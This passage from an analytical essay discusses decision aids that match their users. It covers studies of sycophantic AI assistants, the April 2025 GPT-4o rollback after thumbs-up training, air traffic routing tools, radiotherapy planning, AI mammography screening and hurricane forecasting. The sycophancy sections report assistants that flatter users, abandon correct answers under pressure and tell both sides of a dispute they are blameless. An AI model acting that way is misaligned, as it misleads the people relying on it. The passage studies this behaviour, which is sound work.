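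That assistant still does well on average. Moving halfway to the user's answer leaves half of each of the user's errors, and so a quarter of each squared error, which cuts the average score in the earlier table from 17 to about 4.3. A perfect personal model scores 8, and the assistant does worse than that only if it moves more than about 69% of the way to the user's answer. So sycophantic advice can improve decisions if the assistant knows much more than the user, but it is a poor independent check because its errors are always in the same direction as the user's.

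A user can avoid this kind of sycophancy by asking a neutral question, since the assistant can't agree with an opinion it hasn't seen. Asking neutrally wouldn't work with a conformal aid, which has already learned the user's habits from records. It may also work less well with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

A designer can limit a conformal aid to safe solutions, as the MUFASA researchers did with their replays. But an assistant that discusses any subject has no fixed set of safe solutions, so it may agree with a dangerous plan.

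Sycophancy also includes praise and emotional validation, which have no counterpart in advice such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides people's impressions of sycophantic chatbots into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People linked obsequiousness with negative impressions and excitement with positive ones. Validating a user can require disagreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who confesses to doing something wrong. An assistant that replies "No, you did not" contradicts the user but says what the user hopes to hear.

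### Training on what users approve of

Developers train an assistant partly by rating its replies and adjusting it to make highly rated replies more likely. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues produced early evidence of this in 2023. According to Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), that work found that people can prefer replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. It also found that models changed correct answers under pressure and gave more positive feedback on work that users said was their own.

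A small calculation shows how this can happen without anybody wanting a flatterer. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 85% of replies that agree with them and 65% of replies that contradict them. The assistant's reward is 1 for a thumbs-up plus w for a right answer. On a yes-or-no question where the user is wrong with probability q, contradicting the user earns more only if

w × (2q − 1) > 0.20

When w, the weight on accuracy relative to approval, is 1, the assistant should contradict users who are more than 60% likely to be wrong. When w is 0.25, the threshold rises to 90%. Below 0.2, the assistant should never contradict a user, even one who is certainly wrong. A developer who gives more weight to approval therefore makes the assistant more sycophantic, even if it is still rewarded for accuracy.

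Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

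The warning signs before the release were weak. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

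This is the company's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how fresh the model's data was, so we can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs-up ratings caused. Still, the case is a warning against judging a decision aid by its acceptance rate. A designer who retrained an air traffic aid to maximise acceptance would be rewarding it in much the same way, and replays of controllers' own solutions would score well.

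### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

If sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they already favour, those who consult an assistant should make more extreme choices than those who don't. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions that economists often study. For example, participants divided money between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill, or chose how much to give a stranger.

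Each participant faced ten of these decisions. After reading each problem, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first spent two and a half to four minutes talking to one of two assistants. The opening message, which they could edit, included their leaning. Both assistants used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The baseline assistant was instructed to have a friendly conversation, and the more sycophantic one was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

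The baseline assistant was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Two of the published conversations show the difference. Both participants were deciding how much of their $3 to put into a group fund, and both were leaning towards very little. The baseline assistant worked out the payoffs and suggested a moderate contribution as a middle way, and its user gave $1.61. The other assistant told its user to trust their instincts, and the user gave nothing. (These are only illustrations, and the two people might have made the same choices anyway.)

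Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without an assistant, the gap was about one standard deviation. The table shows how each assistant changed this gap and other measures, adjusted for differences between tasks and between people.

| Change compared with no assistant, in standard deviations | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant | Clear difference between assistants? |
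|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways | −0.21 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Error on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 | No |
| Certainty about one's choice on those tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 | No |
| Certainty about one's choice on other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 | Yes |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.05 | +0.12 | Yes |

The baseline assistant brought people's choices closer together, although it mostly argued for what they already favoured. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The result fits the calculation about turns, in which an assistant that moves partway towards the user still pulls the user towards a better answer. The more sycophantic assistant lost most of this benefit, leaving people's choices about where they would have been with no advice.

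The effects on certainty are more worrying. On tasks without a right answer, the more sycophantic assistant raised people's certainty about 50% more than the baseline did. It also made people who had leaned opposite ways surer of their original leanings, though it didn't push their choices further apart.

On tasks with a right answer, the data don't show that the more sycophantic assistant made people less accurate than the baseline did. The results adjusted for tasks and people point that way (p = 0.09), but the unadjusted reductions in error are nearly the same, at 0.12 and 0.10. The two assistants also didn't clearly differ in how certain they made people on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy made people both more certain and more mistaken.

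Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty with the baseline assistant as a sign that people found it informative. By that reasoning, the more sycophantic assistant should have been even more informative on the tasks without a right answer. Yet participants rated it 0.06 points less useful overall on a five-point scale. Certainty seems a poor measure of how much people have learned, at least when an assistant is instructed to make them feel confident.

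The optimistic result may not extend to more personal matters. Few people take much pride in how they split a hypothetical budget, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm when someone's identity or self-image is at stake.

### What users think of an assistant that holds its ground

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, gave one no special instructions, and told the other two to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. They called the first version "objective", though its answers were not always right. All four versions first took standard tests, some with a simulated user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer.

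| Version | Right answers to neutral questions | Right answers after repeated challenges | Conflicts in which it took both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so comparisons are mainly meaningful within each column. The instructions barely affected the model's knowledge but greatly affected whether its answers stayed consistent with that knowledge. The last column shows how often each version told both parties to a conflict, in separate conversations, that they were not at fault.

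The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions (3.7 against 4.3). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version with no special instructions on any of these measures.

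Users had no chance to see that the objective version was more accurate, so their ratings don't show that they prefer agreeable falsehoods. The tests measured accuracy on factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of policy, where there was often no right answer. Lu and Yin's participants largely stopped relying on agreement once they learned their model's accuracy, and people might also revise their ratings of an objective assistant if they learned it was more accurate.

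People's confidence fell after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the uninstructed version, but they didn't change their opinions more often. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added the most words, about 15 on average, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ between versions of the assistant. The emails were short and fairly easy, so better feedback may have had little room to improve them.

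Users seem to welcome agreement up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were slightly less willing to use the more sycophantic assistant again. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies about personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated neutral and affirmative replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell for sycophantic replies. Ordinary assistants may already agree with users about as much as users like.

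### Advice about conflicts with other people

An assistant given only one side of a dispute can easily take that side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. They trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

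The comparison exaggerates the effect of sycophancy. The sycophantic version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other version to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap therefore combines the effects of unearned support and unearned criticism, and we can't separate them without a third group. If the critical version caused half of the gap, unearned support raised people's conviction by only half a point.

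It is also unclear who was right in these conflicts, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations and had only the participants' accounts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In a second experiment, 804 people read disputes and imagined themselves as the poster, whom the forum had found at fault. The sycophantic reply raised their sense of being in the right by about two points. This is better evidence that agreement can mislead people, but the participants were judging someone else's behaviour from a short text.

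### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and challenging assistants with a neutral one over repeated conversations, as a proper test of sycophancy requires. They assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations where someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone.

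The underlying model tended to agree with users even without instructions, so the researchers passed each of the neutral assistant's replies through a second step that removed validating language. They instructed the challenging assistant to point out contradictions and flaws in the user's reasoning.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the neutral or challenging one. They also felt more understood, found it more helpful, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They were more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging assistant, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. The challenging assistant may therefore have lowered certainty more than the sycophantic one raised it. This is also a reason to suspect that the critical version in Cheng and colleagues' experiment caused part of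 the difference they found.

A study by Ibrahim and colleagues adds to that suspicion. Its 1,099 participants each had a single conversation with an assistant about a conflict. Those with a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those with a neutral one did, and were just as ready to consider the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the studies don't contradict each other, but agreement may do less harm than the original comparison suggested.

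After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people. Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the assistant was also 0.37 points weaker. Both effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow or fade.

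In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the most popular, chosen by 55%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. This looks like a stronger preference for sycophancy than Conlon and Schwardmann found, but the two studies offered different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants compared a very sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the agreement from their neutral assistant.

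### How these results bear on the three charges

The experiments most strongly support the objection that matching makes an aid less useful as an independent check. Suppose a user's stated opinions are right 70% of the time, and an assistant agrees with 95% of the right ones. Suppose it also agrees with wrong opinions as often as each of Naveed and Fain's versions ended up with a wrong answer after repeated challenges. When the assistant agrees, the user is then right 92% of the time with the objective version, 85% with the uninstructed version and 71% with the strongly sycophantic version. The last figure is barely above the original 70%, so the strongly sycophantic version's agreement gives the user almost no information.

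Users don't seem to allow enough for an assistant's tendency to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant made people more confident in their initial leaning, although it would have encouraged them whichever way they leaned.

There is good evidence that sycophantic assistants repeat users' mistakes back to them, but less evidence that this makes users' decisions worse. The strongly sycophantic version accepted wrong answers from a simulated user nearly every time. With real people, errors did not clearly get worse in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, and neither did the quality of emails in Naveed and Fain's study. If someone would have made a mistake anyway, an assistant's agreement harms them only in that a less agreeable assistant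 might have corrected it.

None of these studies shows that agreement entrenches habits. The three-week study comes closest, since its participants discussed poor sleep, unhealthy ways of coping and similar problems. But it mainly measured relationships and attitudes, not whether the habits continued. The experiment with 30 decisions gave people a new problem each time, so they had no habit to keep.

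The results on independence probably apply to air traffic control better than the other results do, because a conformal aid's agreement is also weak evidence that its user's habit is sound. There is less reason to expect the effects on trust and relationships, since controllers don't look to an advisory for emotional support.

### Adapting the manner and not the conclusion

Defenders of agreeable assistants can reply that people want warmth and respect, which an assistant can provide without changing its answer. If so, a designer could adapt an assistant's manner to each user while keeping its conclusions the same for everyone, and would not have to choose between familiar and better advice.

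A reply can be warm and still disagree with the user. *FIGS* (2026) used 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening and the same reasoning. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user's view. Some tests, however, don't distinguish warmth from agreement. ELEPHANT, a widely used test, flagged several replies as sycophantic even though they acknowledged the user's feelings and then disagreed. Naveed and Fain used ELEPHANT for some of their measurements, so their high rates of "validation" may partly reflect politeness.

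In their experiment with written disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the replies the tone of a close friend and made the other half sound more like a machine, while keeping the content the same. The friendly tone didn't change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. The results also suggest that friendliness slightly increased people's trust in the morals of the assistant that told them they were wrong, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but not in those of the one that agreed with them.

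Conlon and Schwardmann's data support the same conclusion. The share of supporting arguments in a conversation was a stronger predictor of how much it changed people's choices than agreement was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant can compliment its users without much effect on their decisions, as long as it still raises opposing arguments.

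Training an assistant to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make AI replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Across four sets of factual and medical questions, the warmer models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion.

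Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause, because three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also kept most of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers suggest that human writing often combines warmth with a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. They leave open whether examples of warm but honest disagreement would prevent this.

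These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who fixed each reply's conclusion before varying its tone. A designer could do the same by having one step work out the answer without seeing the user's opinion and a second step put it into friendly words. The rewriting in the training experiment worked similarly, and a check of 50 rewritten replies supported this approach. The errors appeared only when the trained models had to produce the answer and the warm tone together.

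None of these experiments tested whether people act on correct but unwelcome advice more often when it is delivered warmly. Naveed and Fain could not separate tone from agreement, and Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study kept the instructions on tone fixed. A suitable experiment would vary the tone and the conclusion independently, on problems with right answers, and record what people do. Researchers could run only a limited version with an air traffic aid, because an advisory has little room for warmth. The aid's designer could still vary the wording of the explanation, or have the aid acknowledge the controller's usual turn before recommending a different one.

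## Records of decision aids in daily use

An experiment lasts a few hours or weeks, but a professional may work with the same decision aid for years. Records from daily use can show whether people keep using an aid and what happens to real flights and patients. But most of these records have no control group, so they can't show what would have happened without the aid.

### A conflict probe used in place of paper strips

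URET, the User Request Evaluation Tool, was one of the first conflict probes in American control centres. In a busy American sector, one controller talks to the aircraft and a second plans ahead. URET was designed for the planner, predicting conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and letting the planner test a change of route, level or speed before suggesting it to the other controller. It didn't recommend solutions, so controllers had no advisories to refuse. Using it meant planning further ahead than they usually did.

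The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an early evaluation of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) in Indianapolis with four teams of three controllers. The controllers gave aircraft fewer instructions when they used URET, and no aircraft lost separation. Unaided controllers are cautious and sometimes turn an aircraft that would have passed safely. URET's more accurate predictions showed controllers when a turn was unnecessary.

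Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, observed 192 controllers at four centres in 2004. They concluded that in daily use URET served as an electronic replacement for paper flight strips, and that planning and testing routes was not a significant part of its use. Their interviews with people involved in its development suggest that this was because the developers had concentrated on how to build the system and much less on what controllers needed. The training that Corker and colleagues saw covered how to operate URET, but not how to fit it into the job. URET also seems to have encouraged centres to staff sectors with one controller instead of two, which removed the planner it was designed for.

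Some people feared that URET was causing controllers to lose separation more often, but Corker and colleagues found no systematic trend. Between 2001 and 2002, these errors rose from 46 to 61 in Indianapolis but fell from 42 to 22 in Memphis, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make URET look harmful or helpful depending on the site.

When error reports did blame URET, the most common cause was visual search, at 46%. URET's list of flights could re-sort itself while the controller was looking elsewhere, and the controller then had to find the aircraft again. Only 2% of the errors involved a controller disagreeing with URET. The danger seems to have come mainly from using URET as a list of flights, not from rejecting its predictions. These attributions are not very reliable, though, because controllers had limited immunity for errors while URET was being introduced, which may have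 made it convenient to blame.

### Shortcuts that controllers already used

NASA developed a separate tool from another unplanned use of a conflict probe. *Direct-To Tool for En Route Controllers* (Erzberger, McNally and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1997 trial in Denver in which controllers usually tried to resolve a conflict by sending an aircraft straight to a later point on its flight plan. This worked in about 20% of attempts and also shortened the flight. In a later trial at Fort Worth, controllers used the probe to look for similar shortcuts for aircraft that were not in conflict. They had to search by trial and error, so the engineers automated the search.

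The resulting tool, Direct-To, checks every aircraft in the centre's airspace every 12 seconds. It compares the flying time along the planned route with the time along a straight line to a later point, allowing for wind. If the shortcut saves at least a minute, the tool checks it for conflicts and adds it to the controller's list.

Direct-To's designers gave up some efficiency to keep its advice usable. The fastest path through changing winds is often a curve, but controllers had no practical way to give one to a pilot over the radio. Controllers already cleared aircraft direct to named points, and air traffic specialists helped choose points that suited local procedures. Direct-To therefore comes close to Westin's idea of recommending, in the controller's existing style, something the controller had not foreseen, though it fits controllers in general rather than any individual.

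NASA estimated from a 2001 demonstration around Dallas-Fort Worth that the tool could save 900 minutes of flying time a day. Saving all of that time would require controllers to offer every shortcut and pilots to accept each one.

### Storm detours at American Airlines

Dynamic Weather Routes, a later NASA tool, looks for shorter routes for aircraft already in flight. Airlines plan detours around storms before departure, and the storms often move. In July 2012, NASA and American Airlines began a trial of the tool in Fort Worth, using real flights. The trial's records list potential and actual savings separately.

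Before a suggestion could save any time, a coordinator at the airline had to review it and take it to the flight's dispatcher. The dispatcher could then send it to the crew, who could ask the air traffic controller for the new route. The table, based on *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013), shows how few suggestions got through in the first three months. The first two figures for minutes are calculated from others in the paper.

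| Stage | Flights | Minutes saved or available |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found a shorter route | 637 | About 5,270 |
| Airline staff evaluated it | 156 | About 1,200 |
| Airline staff found it acceptable | 71 | 470 |
| The flight changed route as a result | 11 | 78 |

Staff found 45% of the evaluated routes acceptable. They cancelled 67 of the others without recording a verdict, sometimes because the route might become acceptable later, and leaving those out raises the acceptance rate to about 80%. The acceptable routes were only 11% of all the routes the tool found. The count in the last row is probably too low, because McNally and colleagues counted a flight only if the staff's comments confirmed a request and the route then changed.

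The airline lost far more potential savings by not evaluating routes than by rejecting them. Three quarters of the routes went unevaluated because the airline didn't have enough staff. In daily work, the probability of acceptance in the expected-gain formula has to include the chance that someone looks at the advice in time. During the trial, coordinators printed a picture of each route and carried it to the dispatcher by hand. In one case, the saving shrank from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 before the aircraft changed course.

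The main reasons for refusal were mostly practical:

- The route crossed the streams of aircraft descending into the Dallas airports.
- It conflicted with a standard reroute that traffic managers had imposed.
- It passed too close to the weather.
- It went through a congested sector.

These are mostly considerations that the tool left out or weighted differently than the staff did. In response, its developers made it reject narrow gaps between storms and show which flights had imposed reroutes. As in the FAA's simulator trial, the tool's objective was incomplete, and asking for reasons let the developers correct it.

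Use of the tool grew after those first months. *Dynamic Weather Routes: Two Years of Operational Testing at American Airlines* reports savings of 3,290 minutes on 526 flights between January 2013 and September 2014, or about six minutes per flight. NASA's total, which counts from July 2012, is 3,355 minutes on 538 flights. On one flight from Dallas to New Orleans, the tool helped save 31 minutes.

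Some of these flights might have got a shorter route anyway. McNally and colleagues describe four American flights that left Dallas about 15 minutes apart on the same long detour. The coordinator found similar shortcuts acceptable for all four, each saving 7 to 10 minutes, but no dispatchers were available to request them. Air traffic control still gave the third flight nearly the same shortcut, which saved 7.6 minutes, while the other three flew the whole detour. If the airline had requested all four shortcuts, anyone simply counting the savings would have attributed the third flight's to the tool.

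Two comparisons are meant to allow for this. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, 2013) reports that American's flights saved 10% more on big storm days when staff used the tool than on those when they didn't. The report on two years of testing found that American's flights saved about 20% more than other airlines' flights when the tool was in use. Both results are encouraging, but neither comparison was randomised. Staff may have used the tool on days when shortcuts were easier to find, and airlines differ in their routes and in how often their crews ask for changes.

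Borchers (2014) analysed 752 flights for which American's coordinators accepted advice in 2013 and found that most of the potential savings came from direct routes in clear weather. The tool often identified detours that were no longer necessary, without having to find a path between storms.

### Routes that controllers know

Evans, Sridhar and McNally report in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes* that airline dispatchers accepted 65% of the routes they reviewed. Air traffic control still had to approve the accepted routes. Only 40% of the accepted routes led to an observed saving, and controllers had usually changed those routes first.

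Evans and colleagues suspected that controllers preferred familiar routes. They took 29 days of advice from the summer of 2014 and checked whether aircraft had flown each recommended route, or its segments, in April 2015.

| Decision | Share of accepted routes in common use | Share of rejected routes in common use |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers, all routes | 73% | 42% |
| Controllers, all routes | 96% | 66% |
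| Dispatchers, routes with an added waypoint | 25% | 59% |
| Controllers, routes with an added waypoint | 93% | 25% |

An added waypoint is a turning point between the aircraft and the place where it rejoins its flight plan, usually added to avoid weather. Dispatchers often accepted unfamiliar routes with an added waypoint, but controllers hardly ever issued them. This makes some sense, since an airline pays for the extra fuel and a controller has to fit the flight in with other traffic. However, only 28 of these routes were in the controllers' accepted group. In *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Route Advisories*, Evans and Lee found much the same pattern for all routes using traffic from the summer of 2015, with 97% of accepted routes and 69% of rejected ones in use.

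These percentages make the controllers' preference look clearer than it is. If a controller changed a suggested route before issuing it, Evans and colleagues counted the suggestion as rejected and the controller's own version as accepted. Routes that controllers chose themselves would naturally be ones that controllers commonly use. Common routes may also be common for good reasons, such as staying clear of arriving traffic, so controllers may have rejected uncommon routes because they lacked those advantages rather than because they were unfamiliar.

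Using familiar routes would reduce the time saved only slightly. Evans and colleagues took 50 suggestions from one half-hour in May 2013, looked for nearby routes made up of commonly flown segments, and found adequate ones for 42. The average saving fell by 47 seconds, from 11.3 minutes to 10.5. Higher acceptance could make up for this. By the expected-gain formula, if 40% of the original routes would lead to a saving, just over 43% of the familiar ones would need to do so. When the researchers chose routes for popularity instead of time saved, the average saving fell to 8.9 minutes, which raises the required rate to about 51%.

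This is probably the best case for compromise in the air traffic records, because the researchers calculated how much less time the familiar routes would save. But they used data from past flights and never offered those routes to controllers. A trial could have switched at random between the two kinds of route and counted the minutes actually saved.

Air traffic controllers can also come to accept unfamiliar advice by seeing that it works. The National Research Council describes a NASA tool that recommended landing sequences and runways at Dallas-Fort Worth. The council warns that controllers may distrust advice that differs from their usual methods, but reports that their confidence grew once they had used the tool with live traffic and seen traffic flow improve by 13%. The developers had also spent years adapting the tool to local conditions with controllers' help, which may have contributed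 to that confidence.

### Radiotherapy plans for simulated and real treatment

People may judge advice differently when they have to act on it. McIntosh and colleagues tested this with radiotherapy plans in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (2021). A plan sets the radiation dose for each part of the body and must balance killing the tumour against sparing nearby organs.

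For each patient, doctors compared a plan made by a program with one made by a person, without being told which was which. They did this first for 50 past patients, when their choice could not affect treatment, and then for 50 new patients, who received the chosen plan.

| Doctors' judgement of the machine's plans | Past patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for treatment | 92% | 86% |
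| Preferred to the human plan | 83% | 61% |

The doctors still preferred most of the program's plans, and the program cut the median planning time from 118 hours to 47. But they preferred its plans less often, by 22 percentage points, when they were choosing for real patients. A general dislike of machines can't easily explain the drop, since the doctors didn't know which plans came from the program. They may have examined the plans more carefully or become more cautious about unusual features when a patient's health was at stake.

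The two groups contained different patients, treated at different times, so the stakes may not explain the whole drop in acceptance. McIntosh and colleagues measured doctors' choices, not how patients fared, so we can't tell whether the doctors chose better when their choices mattered. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with acceptance rates from simulators. If acceptance fell as much outside the laboratory, a designer who relied on the simulated figure would overestimate the gain by about a third.

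### AI and breast cancer screening

The best evidence from daily practice is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays in the group screened without AI. In the other group, a program first gave each examination a risk score, then one radiologist read most examinations and two read those with the highest scores.

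Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Both percentages are shares of all cancers found at screening or diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers). According to ecancer's report on the trial (January 2026), interim results also showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

Radiologists could see the program's risk score and the areas it had marked as suspicious while they made their own judgement, so the program was not an independent reader. The trial shows that this way of combining people and AI worked well, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from a second opinion with different errors and how much from directing radiologists' attention. A radiologist who sees a low score may also look less carefully. A trial could test for this by having radiologists, in a random half of cases, record their judgement before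 seeing the program's.

It is also unclear how much the extra detection helps patients. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If that figure is accurate, a group that would have had 74 cancers found at screening and 26 found later without AI would have about 95 found at screening and 23 found later with it. That is about 21 more cancers found at screening but only three fewer found later. Some of the other 18 might have appeared after the next screening, when treatment could have been harder, and some might never have caused harm.

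This trial shows that an aid can be accepted without matching its user's habits. The program changed who read the X-rays and where they looked, and the screening service still detected more cancers. However, the service had made the program part of its procedure, so radiologists, unlike the airline staff with storm detours, did not have to choose each time whether to consult the aid.

### Hurricane forecasters and a better model

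Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center learn within days how far off their forecasts were, because they can compare them with each storm's actual path. They have used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools.

Nevertheless, Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the center's official ones for the season through September 6. The two did about equally well on storm strength.

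Since forecasters consult the model, they could have matched its accuracy by copying its predicted path. They had reasons not to. Combining several forecasts often beats relying on one, because some of their errors cancel. Suppose one source has a typical error of 1, another has a typical error of r, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The typical error of their average is then

½ × √(1 + r² + r)

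If the second source's errors are 20% larger than the first's, averaging the two reduces the typical error to about 0.95 times the first source's. If they are 60% larger, averaging raises it to about 1.14 times. The break-even point is about 30%. A forecaster who weights an excellent model and a much worse one equally can therefore do worse than the excellent model alone, even though consulting several sources is usually a good habit.

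The official errors at five days were up to 43% larger than the model's, which suggests that forecasters gave the model too little weight, at least at that range. But that was the model's largest advantage, and a partial season contains few storms. It was also harder to know in June than in September which source deserved more weight. Forecasters also have aims besides predicting a storm's path accurately. For example, they try to avoid large swings between successive forecasts because people use the forecasts to plan evacuations.

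These records can't show how much the model has already helped, because there is no parallel set of official forecasts made without it. Forecasters may have improved a great deal by using the model and still have been less accurate than it. Following better advice only partly is sometimes a sensible safeguard against its mistakes, but in hurricane forecasting researchers can measure how much accuracy that safeguard loses and adjust the safeguard.

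### Systems trained on local practice

The most direct evidence on entrenchment would come from an aid that learned from its users and then advised them for years. Recommenders of clinical orders are a promising source of such evidence. When a doctor orders tests, drugs and other care for a newly admitted patient, a recommender can suggest what doctors at that hospital usually order for similar patients.

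In *An evaluation of clinical order patterns machine-learned from clinician cohorts stratified by patient mortality outcomes*, Wang, Hom and colleagues (2018) trained such a system on records from one American teaching hospital and compared its suggestions with clinical guidelines for six common diagnoses. The system trained on all the doctors' records agreed with the guidelines better than the hospital's hand-written lists of standard orders did. Training it only on records from doctors whose patients had died less often than expected did not improve agreement, probably because the system then had less data.

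Common local practice turned out to be a better guide than a list written by a committee, which is moderately good news for group models. But good agreement on average can hide a few harmful habits that most doctors at a hospital share. The researchers also used past records and gave no doctor the suggestions, so the study tests what a copy of local practice contains, not whether using one keeps that practice from changing.

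At NASA, Evans and others took a similar approach to air routes, training models on past route changes around Fort Worth to predict which requests controllers would accept. The best model achieved an F-score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted with the share of its predicted acceptances that were correct. Evans and Lee extended this work with a system that generates options from historical routes and estimates the probability that controllers will accept each one.

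These systems could save everyone the time spent on hopeless requests, but a designer who makes acceptance the goal risks repeating the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o and its thumbs-up ratings. Filtering routes by past use can also exclude new ones. In one test, Evans and colleagues required every suggested route to have appeared more than ten times in a month of past traffic, so the tool could never be the first to suggest a good new shortcut, however much time it saved. If controllers relied on the tool to find shortcuts, that route might stay unused.

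No one yet knows whether this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues and the NASA researchers tested their systems on past decisions and did not track what users did after months of receiving the advice. A hospital or control centre could find out by introducing such an aid in randomly chosen units first and comparing how quickly units with and without it adopt a new guideline or a newly opened route.
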